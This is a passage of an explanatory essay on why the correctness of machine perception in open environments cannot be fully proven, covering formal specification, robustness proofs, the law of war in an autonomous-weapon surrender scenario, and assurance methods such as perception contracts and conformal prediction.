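# Why machine perception in open environments cannot be proven correct, and what assurance can be given instead

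## What it would mean to prove that a machine sees correctly

Machine perception converts sensor readings, such as camera images, radar echoes or laser range measurements, into statements about the world like "person, 12 metres ahead" or "centre line, 2 metres to the left". Driverless cars, self-taxiing aircraft and some weapons rely on it. The conversion is usually done by a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Formal verification, a much older branch of computer science, produces a mathematical proof that a system meets a written requirement for every input the requirement covers, including inputs that nobody thought to test.

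Engineers would like to prove that a machine's perception is correct, because a perception error in a car or a weapon can kill someone. Whether they can is in dispute, at least for places that nobody controls, such as a street or a battlefield. Much of the dispute is about what "correct" could mean there.

### From sensor reading to action

The perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the world. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A camera takes an image, and a neural network, the perception component, uses it to estimate the aircraft's position, in particular its distance from the centre line. A controller turns the estimate into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image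 from the new position. The controller has only the estimate, not the true position, so even a flawless controller will steer the aircraft to the wrong place if the estimate is wrong.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes an error of this kind found in simulation. The simulated car kept to its lane until a neural network estimated that some traffic cones were less than 15 metres away, then changed lanes to avoid the cones and the broken-down car behind them. A search program made small changes to the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the moving car. In one case, the broken-down car was orange and the network failed to detect the cones against it, so the moving car began changing lanes too late and crashed. Someone checking the 15-metre rule line by line would have found no error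 in it.

### The three parts of a proof

A proof about such a system needs three things in mathematical form: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) labels these S, E and Φ. A verification tool combines S with E and checks the combination against Φ. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the system breaks the requirement.

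One of their examples is automatic emergency braking. S takes in the camera, the network, the controller and the vehicle, and E takes in the other vehicles and the pedestrians. Φ fits on one line, in a notation called signal temporal logic:

G [ vehicle moving ⇒ dist(vehicle, object) > Δ ]

The G stands for "at all times". Whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from any object around it must exceed a safe minimum, Δ. The formula constrains the behaviour of the whole car without mentioning pixels or defining a pedestrian, and specifications at that level are fairly easy to write.

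Any proof the tool finds is about S and E as written. It applies to a real car on a real road only as far as S and E resemble the car and the road.

On the system side, the mismatch can be as small as a rounding error. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the hardware and the order of the steps. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that a tool whose guarantee covers a network's full-precision output may still miss outputs the network produces on a particular machine, and that every verifier known to the researchers had this weakness. They expect a fix to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as that it always performs the same calculation in the same order. That would be laborious, but it looks like a solvable engineering problem.

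The environment is even harder to model, because no formula gives a camera's image as a function of the light, the surfaces in view, the weather and the dirt on the lens. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a second learned model, a "perception surrogate", which generates an image from a state of the scene and a random input. Proof techniques built for simpler systems then apply again, but the resulting theorem covers only images that the surrogate can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

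### A sorting routine and a person detector

Perception differs most from the programs that people have verified in its specification, Φ. Sorting a list of numbers, by comparison, has a short and complete specification. *Loop invariants* (2012) specifies that the output is in increasing order and is a permutation of the input, with the same elements occurring the same number of times. Both conditions are necessary, because a routine that overwrote every entry with zero would still satisfy the ordering condition.

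Together the two conditions allow only one correct output for each input. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), which uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, includes a theorem that if two lists are both in order and have the same elements, they are the same list. For the input 9, 3, 6, 9, the only correct output is therefore 3, 6, 9, 9, and we can work that out without looking at the world.

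With a specification like that, a failed proof is informative. De Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015), in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, tried to verify Java's built-in sorting routine. They found that it could crash, worked out the conditions that caused this, wrote a repaired version, and produced a machine-checked proof that the bug was gone.

A person detector also takes a list of numbers as input, the brightness values of the pixels, and outputs "person" or "no person". The answer "person" is correct only if there is a person in front of the camera. A photograph of a man and a photograph of a waxwork of him could in principle be identical pixel for pixel, but the right answer would be "person" for the first and "no person" for the second. So, unlike in sorting, the input does not fully determine the correct output.

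Bollig (2026) makes a related point about an animal classifier in *Verification of Neural Networks*. The classifier is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but a proof would need a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. The next section discusses why we lack such a definition and whether one is possible.

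Correctness can still have a precise definition in some cases. Mitra and colleagues define it as a relation between the estimate and the true state of the world, with the image left out. For a lane-keeping car, they consider it unrealistic to specify lane markings in terms of the colour density of pixels. It is easy, though, to require that the car's estimated distance from the centre of the lane differ from the true distance by no more than some bound. Writing s for the true distance, ŝ for the estimate and r for the bound, they give the requirement as

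|s − ŝ|² − r ≤ 0

They acknowledge that a tool that analyses a neural network cannot verify this requirement, because it works on the network's inputs and outputs, and s is neither. Someone has to measure s. A simulator provides the true value for free, but measuring it on an instrumented test track costs money. The definition therefore works for quantities that an instrument can measure, and distance from the centre of a lane is one of the most favourable cases.

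### Correctness and robustness

Headlines about "verified" neural networks usually concern something other than correctness. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a tool for specifying and verifying learned models, notes that research has largely concentrated on a narrow set of properties, above all one called local robustness. Take one image x, a network f and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

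f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

In other words, no change to the image of size at most ε changes the label. This is a mathematical statement that doesn't refer to the world outside the computer, and tools can often prove or refute it for networks of moderate size.

A robust detector can still be wrong. One that answered "no person" to every image would be robust at every x and for every ε. A detector may also label every picture in a test set correctly but change its answer when one of them gets slightly darker.

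Suppose a human has confirmed that an image x shows a person, every image within ε of x still shows a person, and the network labels x correctly. A robustness proof at x is then also a correctness proof for all the images within ε of x. Robustness matters because adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model misreads them, often lie within such a range. But the guarantee covers only images close to one photograph. A street camera delivers images of other people in other light, and there is no reason to expect them to fall within a tiny distance of anything in the test set.

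If robustness means that no tiny change to an image may alter its label, a network can be robust around every possible image only by giving them all the same label. This is because a long chain of tiny changes can turn any image into any other, and the label would have to stay the same at every step. Seshia and colleagues avoid this problem in one version of the global property by requiring a "suitably-defined" similarity between outputs instead of equality, though someone still has to define the similarity.

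### Closed and open worlds

How useful a proof is in practice depends heavily on E. An environment is closed if its designers can list in advance the objects, behaviours and conditions that will occur in it. A fenced-off robot cell in a factory comes close. In an open environment, no such list is possible. Dreossi and colleagues give the example of city traffic, where a modeller cannot be sure how many people and vehicles will be present, which ones they will be, or what they intend to do. They add that engineers often use machine learning precisely because the setting is too complicated to describe, which makes it hard to supply the description a proof needs.

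*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* states the limit exactly. A system that passes the proof is safe for every condition in Ξ, the set of environmental conditions under consideration. Ξ can include every condition that could occur in a closed environment, but in an open one it is only someone's best attempt at a list. The difference between closed and open environments is one of degree, and it can change quickly. For example, a taxiway is a nearly closed environment, but it becomes more open when a deer walks onto it.

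In war, enemies also try to create situations that are not on the list. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and an enemy who learns what a sensor responds to has every reason to supply it or hide it.

### The doorway

Suppose an armed machine is covering a street during fighting. A person steps out of a doorway with raised hands, holding something pale. The person is in view of the machine's camera, and its software will either fire or hold fire.

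If the machine does this alone, it is an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, defines such a weapon in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* as one that, once a human has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon applies force when its sensor readings match a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when or where. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The definition covers landmines and some of the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, but not a drone that only navigates by itself or software that recommends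 targets to an officer.

The ICRC also reports that present-day autonomous weapons are typically used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and under a supervisor who can intervene. The doorway case is therefore mostly a future one, but it is still the right test because it combines nearly everything that makes perception hard in one scene. To respond properly, the machine's software would have to settle four questions.

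- Whether this is a person, and not a reflection, a dummy or a coat on the back of the door. This is the ordinary business of a person detector. There is a fact of the matter, and anybody standing in the street could check it.
- What the person is holding. At a distance the pale thing may fill only a few dozen pixels. It could be a shirt, a bandage, a sheet of paper, a phone or a grenade. Here too there is a fact that someone could check, at some risk.
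- What the person means. Raised hands may signal surrender, or "don't shoot, I live here". The ICRC warns that the movements of a soldier who puts down a weapon and raises his hands could look, as sensor data, like those of a soldier about to shoulder one. Even a white flag has no single meaning. The ICRC lists Belgium, Cameroon and France among the states that read it as surrender, and Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that read it as a wish to negotiate.
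- Whether the person is sincere. Someone who plans to throw a grenade from close range has every reason to look exactly like someone who is giving up. Until he acts, the two could produce the same images.

The correct answer can also change before the weapon fires. A fighter who was a lawful target when the camera took the picture may be a protected person a second later.

One could write a specification for the doorway in the style of the braking formula: at all times, if the person is surrendering, the weapon does not fire. The logic is no more complicated than that of the safe distance rule. The difficulty is that no instrument measures whether a person is surrendering.

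### The law at the doorway

No treaty yet covers autonomous weapons as a class. States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but committed to no binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Until a treaty exists, the general law of war applies to the doorway case. Much of that law is in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states and has five articles that matter here.

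Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. It forbids attacking a person "who is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, so an attacker who fails to notice a surrender is not excused if he should have noticed it. A person qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or is unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself. The protection lasts only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The test for surrender is what the person expresses and then does, so a soldier at the doorway does not have to know the person's private intentions. Article 37 separately forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender to betray his trust, which the law calls perfidy.

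Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighters. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, that person counts as one. So if the figure in the doorway might be a resident, the attacker must presume that he is. But under the third paragraph of Article 51, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

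The rest of Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or if the effects of the weapon or method cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The ban also covers any attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The second condition matters most for a weapon that relies on machine perception, because such a weapon can be directed at a military objective only as reliably as it can recognise one.

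Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or is under special protection, and civilians should get a warning unless circumstances do not permit one. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, stresses that these duties are limited to what is "feasible".

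These articles use the terms "clearly", "should be recognized", "doubt" and "feasible", but give no number that an engineer could put into Φ. Lawyers disagree about whether that is a defect.

### Four views

Some computer scientists hold that a formal specification of what a perception component should output is, as Dreossi and colleagues put it, "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write, so nobody can prove such a component correct. Others, including Mitra and colleagues, reply that engineers can assume a bound on the perception error, prove the whole system safe under that bound, and then collect evidence that the bound holds under stated conditions. Some military lawyers argue that imperfect recognition can be lawful and acceptable because the law requires human soldiers to take feasible care, not to have proof. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*,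 argue that the law does not even set one fixed threshold of certainty. The ICRC wants a treaty that forbids autonomous weapons to target people at all, because a generalised target profile is unlikely to capture the open-ended range of signs by which people show that they are protected from attack.

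## The view that correct perception cannot be specified, and so cannot be proven

Sceptics give three arguments that perception cannot be proven correct. The first is that nobody can write down which images show a person. The second is that two different situations can produce the same image, and no program can then be right about both. The third is that a proof about the physical world depends on a model of that world, which may be wrong. Only the second establishes a mathematical impossibility, and it rules out less than one might expect.

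### Which images show a person

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each number has 256 possible values, so there are about 10^362,507 possible images. Almost all of them look like the static on an untuned television. A specification for a person detector would have to identify which of the remaining images show a person.

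Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, looked at what such a specification would need for a self-driving car. They began with a requirement in plain words: for any image containing pedestrians, whatever the weather or the camera angle, the car detects and avoids all of them. Stating this mathematically takes a description of every image that contains pedestrians, with their locations. They write that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, and that one made by hand would be tiresome to build and still incomplete. Every array of pixel values is technically an image, but "few of them make sense, and one cannot describe which ones". They are left with

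∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here f is the network and x is an image. The question mark after ∈ stands for the images that the requirement covers, and the one after Φ stands for the requirement itself.

Neither the number of possible images nor the use of neural networks is the obstacle. A routine that sorts lists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255 has exactly as many possible inputs as there are images, and the two conditions for correct sorting cover all of them. Researchers have also proven safety properties of a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That network does not have to find the intruding aircraft in an image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that its inputs already include the aircraft's position, so the requirements can be written as inequalities between inputs and outputs.

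Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for a module that tells humans from other objects. They think writing one is "hard, perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test. Presumably they mean tasks where human judgement is the only standard. Dreossi and colleagues reached much the same judgement, but they belong to the same group at Berkeley, and Seshia is an author of both papers. The view is therefore one group's expert judgement, and neither paper proves it. Both avoid the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead.

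Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that specifying pedestrian detection is circular, as Bollig does for cats and dogs, because anyone who could find every pedestrian without mistakes would already have solved the problem. This circularity helps explain why nobody has a specification, but it doesn't show that none can exist. A program that never erred but took a week per image would be too slow to use in a car, but it would still be an excellent standard for checking a fast detector.

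In one sense a specification could exist, because the number of possible images is finite. Showing each one to a hundred people and recording the majority's answer would produce a table that settles every case, including posters, mannequins and a single arm at the edge of the frame. Nobody could compile this table, because it would need far more entries than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, but that obstacle is practical rather than logical. The more serious problem is that the table would record what people think an image shows, and all hundred could be wrong, for example by mistaking a waxwork for a man.

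### One image, two facts

Suppose the person in the doorway is holding a pistol, which may be real or a good replica.

1. In one situation the pistol is real. In another it is a replica of the same shape and colour, and everything else in the scene is the same. The camera records the same image, x, in both.
2. The detector computes its output from the image alone, so it gives the same answer, f(x), in both.
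3. The correct answer is "real" in one situation and "replica" in the other.
4. Whatever f(x) is, it is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

The argument applies however the detector works, so a larger network or more training data would not help. Choosing at random would not help either. If the detector answers "real" with probability p, its chance of error is 1 − p when the pistol is real and p when it is a replica, and these sum to 1 for every p. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists indistinguishability as one of five mechanisms behind the field's impossibility theorems.

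The argument rules out a perfect detector, but not a low error rate. Suppose the pistol is real nine out of ten times that this image occurs. A detector that uses only the image can do no better than to answer "real" every time and be wrong one time in ten. If ambiguous images are rare, the overall error rate could still be tiny. How rare they are on a given street has to be measured, and an enemy with a supply of replicas can make them more common.

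Another sensor helps if its reading differs between the two situations. The detector then computes its answer from both x and the new reading, z, so the argument applies only to situations where x and z are both the same. Radar may distinguish metal from plastic, and a sharper lens may show a seam that was too small for the old one. But a real pistol with its firing pin removed would probably look the same to either as one that works.

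More time helps in the same way, because a video is just a longer input. A man can be distinguished from a waxwork because he will eventually move. Sincere and feigned surrender are harder to distinguish, because they differ only in what the person intends. An observer who waits will eventually see the difference, but possibly only after the person has thrown a grenade.

A soldier watching the same video would face the same problem, so the argument is not by itself a reason to prefer a human observer. People do better only if they know something that the camera does not record, or can do something to find out, such as shouting at the person to turn round, which a machine with a loudspeaker could also do.

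Much also depends on what the specification requires. "Object that looks like a pistol" is a correct description in both situations, and so is "cannot tell". For surrender, the law may require no more than such a description. Article 41 does not depend on private intentions, so the right response to a sincere surrender and to a perfect imitation would be the same, at least until the imitator attacks. For the pistol, a description that fits both situations does not settle whether the machine may fire.

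### A proof about a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to get safety guarantees for AI systems that act in the physical world. The method combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system safe according to both. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He objects to papers that claim too much for formal verification, not to formal verification itself.

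The best-known successes of formal verification are proofs about software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with a mathematically checked guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the program, but not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer.

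To extend such a proof to a physical outcome, an engineer would need exact rules for how the relevant part of the world behaves and accurate data about its starting state. The engineer would also have to establish that the deployed machine matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring, and stays that way. In the doorway example, the rules would have to cover human behaviour, and the data would have to include whether the man has a grenade, which is one of the things the perception component was supposed to find out.

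The standard way to verify a system in an uncertain environment is to use a model that allows more behaviours than can really occur. If the system is safe in all of them, it is safe in the real ones. Seshia and colleagues expect this to fail for a car in rush-hour traffic, because the verification tool would report so many spurious failures that its results would be useless. For example, if the model lets any pedestrian jump in front of the car at any moment, no moving car can be proven safe. They also think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that the model needs.

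A probabilistic guarantee still depends on a model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a safeguard that would weight several theories of the world by the evidence for each, and reject an action if they indicate that its probability of causing harm might be too high. A commentary, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, points out that the guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. A set of slightly wrong theories may still give good estimates in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

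Engineers can avoid modelling the environment if they prove a weaker claim. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. The simulated car that missed the traffic cones might well have passed such a check, because the fault was in its knowledge.

The world-model argument is sound, but it applies to all of engineering. A calculation that a bridge will stand is also about a model of the bridge. Engineers trust it because many measurements have shown that steel behaves predictably, much more so than pedestrians do. The force of the argument therefore depends on how much of the world a proof has to describe. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would take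 something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A proof that a machine cannot make any sequence on a list of known pathogens would be far more modest, and his objection barely applies to it. As *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out, stating the model formally also makes the assumptions about the environment explicit.

### What Young proves

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical, not just practical. If that were right for perception, the missing specification would be more than a practical obstacle. But the paper is a three-page summary of ongoing work, without full proofs, and neither of its two mathematical results is about perception.

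One result concerns concepts such as "harm". Young treats the truth about harm as a random variable O and the specification as another, I. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are about O at the start, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is that whenever an external concept has H(O) > 0,

I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains. Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source, and from the "externality" of the concept, meaning that harm is something outside the specification.

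The data processing inequality gives only "less than or equal to". By definition,

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification's verdict. If the verdict settles the matter, that term is zero and the two sides of Young's inequality are equal. For example, let O be the result of a fair coin toss and I an accurate report of it. Then H(O) is one bit and I(O; I) is also one bit. The strict inequality therefore has to come from externality, and externality can supply it only if it means that every specification leaves something out. But that is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

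An early version of Young's *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025), which discusses the result at greater length, acknowledges that the assumptions about formal systems and external reference could be challenged. It also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a formal definition of harm, but someone still has to choose the default against which outcomes are compared. Roughly, an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than that default and a different event would have led to a better one.

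The pistol and its replica give Young's inequality a firmer basis. Let Y be whether the pistol is real and X the image. If some image occurs with both real and replica pistols, then H(Y | X) > 0, and for every detector f

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X) < H(Y)

The strict sign now follows from a fact about cameras and pistols that anyone can check.

Young's other result, in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), is about whether an AI system can verify that it has interpreted its rules correctly. Young models the rules as a statement with n ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, plus constraints on which meanings can go together. The task is to decide whether any combination of meanings satisfies all the constraints. In the paper's example, the terms "helpful", "honest" and "privacy" have eight combinations of meanings, and two constraints rule out three of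 them, leaving five.

Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into it. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. But this result is about worst cases, and some instances are easy even when n is large. A computer can also settle any instance by trying all 2^n combinations. Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex constraints cannot have checked them completely, but this does not follow for a particular set of rules, which may be easy to check.

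Consistency also does not guarantee correctness. Software could interpret "do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" consistently and still fail to detect raised hands. Young's remedy is to limit a machine's speed, force and reach in hardware, whatever its software does. Proving that a motor cannot exceed a certain force does not require defining a person.

### Undecidability and a finite network

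Some sceptics appeal to the limits of logic. *Impossibility Results in AI* concludes that nobody can ever obtain a proof of 100% safety, because of "the limits of deductive systems" and because we do not know the axioms of the physical world. The unknown axioms are the world-model problem again. The limit of deduction that seems most relevant to programs is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting the number 7. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

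The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, including programs that may run forever, but proofs about individual programs are still possible. For example, de Gouw and colleagues proved that their repair of Java's sorting routine was free of the bug they had found.

A trained image classifier is also much simpler than programs can be in general. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues note, deep neural networks have no loops, so a fixed network finishes after a fixed number of steps. Questions about its outputs are decidable because a computer could in principle run it on all 10^362,507 possible input images, though this would take far too long in practice. Verification tools avoid the enumeration by translating the network into logical formulas, but exact checking is NP-hard and can still be too slow. Undecidability can return when the thing to verify is a whole vehicle that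 moves through a continuous world for an unlimited time. Even then, it only rules out a method that works for all such systems, and a proof about one of them may still exist.

Counting arguments have a similar weakness, because the rarity of safe functions doesn't show that a given function can't be verified. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) considers all the functions that turn m yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. There are 2^(2^m) of them, so if exactly one is safe, the safe fraction is 2^(−2^m). With two inputs, that is one function in 16. A function picked at random is therefore unlikely to be safe, but we can check whether a given function is safe by trying all four possible input combinations. Correct sorting routines are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, yet people have verified them.

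Suppose a computer were fast enough to run a person detector on every possible image. Checking the detector's outputs would still require the correct answer, "person" or "no person", for each image. For nearly all the images, nobody has written that answer down, and an image that could equally be of a man or of his waxwork has no correct answer.

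## The view that proof is possible within a stated model of the world

Engineers who think proof is possible describe scenes instead of images. They therefore don't need a description of every image that shows a person, which sceptics ask for and nobody has. A scene description includes the camera's position and angle, such as half a metre to the left of the centre line and turned 10 degrees to the right. With a rule that converts scenes into images, the correct position and angle are known for every image the rule can produce. A proof can then cover all of these images, including ones that nobody has ever seen.

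Sanjit Seshia, who doubted in earlier papers that anyone can specify what a person detector should output, also co-wrote the survey by Mitra and colleagues, which collects methods for proving things about systems with cameras. The two positions are compatible because these methods prove narrower claims than "this network recognises people".

### A road described by two numbers

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, claim the first proof that a network's output is correct, within a stated tolerance, for every input of interest. Their specification has two main parts. The state space, S, contains every state of the world that the proof should cover. The observation process gives, for each state s, the images that a camera could record in it. Writing f for the network and λ(s) for the true value in state s, the error at an image x is

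e(x) = the largest |f(x) − λ(s)| over all states s in S that could produce x

This definition handles ambiguous images. If two states produce the same image, the error at that image is the larger of the errors for the two states. For a classifier, the error is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, so an image that could show either a real pistol or a replica gets an error of 1 whatever the network answers. The method would not certify a pistol detector on that image, which is the right result.

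No computer can run the network on every possible image, so the method divides the state space into small cells and covers the images with "tiles", one for each cell.

1. For each cell, find the lowest and highest true values in it, l and u.
2. Find the darkest and brightest that each pixel can be while the camera is anywhere in the cell. These ranges define a box that contains every image from the cell, plus some images that no camera position would produce.
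3. Use a robustness verification tool to calculate bounds l′ and u′ on the network's output for all images in the box.
4. The error in the cell is then at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

For example, suppose the camera's true offset in a cell is between 3.0 and 3.1, and the network's output for the box is between 2.8 and 3.4. The error is then at most 0.4. The cell supplies the true value that a robustness tool lacks.

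Yang and Rinard tried this on an idealised road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera could be up to 40 units to either side of the centre line, where a unit is roughly 5 centimetres, and could turn up to 60 degrees either way. A network estimated the camera's offset and angle from greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees gave 960,000 tiles, and the calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99% of the state space, the bound on the offset error was below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. They also found offset errors as large as 9.12 units in individual images they sampled, so the high worst-case bound was mostly due to real mistakes by the network.

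The computing time grows quickly with the number of variables. If the height of the sun were a third variable with 1,000 steps, there would be 960 million tiles, and at the same speed the calculation would take about 20 months. Yang and Rinard expect the method to work for other problems that have few variables and an observation process that can be modeled precisely, but a street full of people meets neither condition.

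### Putting the simulator inside the proof

CAMUS, the framework by Girard-Satabin and colleagues, uses a driving simulator as the rule that converts scenes into images. The simulator's settings, s, include the number of pedestrians and their positions, so the requirement no longer needs a list of all images that contain pedestrians. It covers every setting of the simulator instead. Writing g(s) for the image that the simulator generates and p for the perception network, the requirement is

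‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s in S

The network must recover the settings from the image with an error of at most ε. Developers can leave out irrelevant settings, such as decorative details, and require the network to recover only the pedestrians' positions. A separate component then turns those positions into driving decisions. A developer who takes the car to a country with different traffic rules would have to prove only the decision component correct again.

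In this proof, a "pedestrian" is whatever the simulator draws as a pedestrian. This settles the definition, but the proof applies to real pedestrians only as far as the simulated ones represent them. If the simulator has no wheelchair users, the proof does not cover them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the images must look realistic and represent the variety of cases the car will meet, but they don't offer a way to prove either.

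The framework was also far from practical use when published. The tool could translate neural networks into logical formulas, but not simulators. The example was a short program that drew white one-pixel obstacles on a black square, and the network had to raise an alarm if any obstacle was in the lower half. That rule is easy to write in terms of pixels, so the example does not really test the idea. The abstract claims a successful proof for the example, but the paper postpones the experimental results to a later version.

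Other researchers have used mathematical models of the camera with somewhat richer scenes. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that builds an artificial world from triangles and groups all the camera positions that give identical images. It took about an hour for the largest worlds its developers tried, which had up to 800 triangle edges. A later version scales substantially better, but a realistic street scene can contain millions of triangles.

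### Perception contracts and a braking car

A perception contract avoids modelling the camera. It is a stated limit on perception error, from which engineers prove that the whole system is safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. Let R be a set of safe states in which the controller could keep the system if it had perfect perception. The contract must satisfy two conditions:

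- Conformance: whenever the system is in a state x in R, under any of the environmental conditions considered, the estimate that perception actually returns is in M(x).
- Correctness: whenever the system is in a state in R and the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.

Correctness involves no images or perception network, so engineers can prove it with methods they have used on control systems for decades. Conformance is a claim about the real perception component, and engineers check it against data.

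Suppose a vehicle travels at 10 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

The contract is that the estimated distance to the person is always within 2 metres of the true distance. The controller brakes as soon as the estimate is 12 metres or less. While the estimate is above 12 metres, the true distance is above 10. So if the vehicle starts with an estimate above 12 metres, it has at least 10 metres left when it begins to brake, which is provably enough if we ignore delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds would use up another metre, so the controller would have to brake at 13.

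The proof works for a network of any size because the only fact it uses about the network is the bound. However, the vehicle will sometimes be more cautious than necessary. When the estimate is 12 metres, the person may really be 14 metres away, and the vehicle then stops 4 metres short.

Suppose the detector misses the person. There is then no estimate within 2 metres of the true distance, so the premise is false and the proof does not apply. The controller works as designed, but the vehicle still hits the person. The proof assumes conformance, which includes the detector's ability to detect people at all. Checking conformance also requires cases where the truth is known, and these are much harder to collect for surrender than for distance.

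The simplest kind of contract sets a single error bound for all conditions. Mitra and colleagues say that this works in fairly stationary environments but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. If fog can cause errors of 20 metres, for example, our vehicle has to brake at an estimated distance of 30 metres, even on a clear day. More flexible contracts allow different errors in different states.

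Engineers can also use contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They start with a wide range of conditions and look for a contract that satisfies both requirements. If there is none, they narrow the range and try again. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this method to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. In another method, engineers assume that perception may return any estimate, then calculate which sequences of estimates would keep an aircraft on the taxiway. They can use the result as a requirement when they train and test the network.

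### Getting the bound from data

In the braking example we simply assumed the 2-metre bound. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for obtaining one from measurements. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the standard calibration rule. A team measures the perception error in N cases where it knows the truth, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new case with probability at least 1 − α, it takes as its bound the error in position

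k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and a target of 95%, k is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

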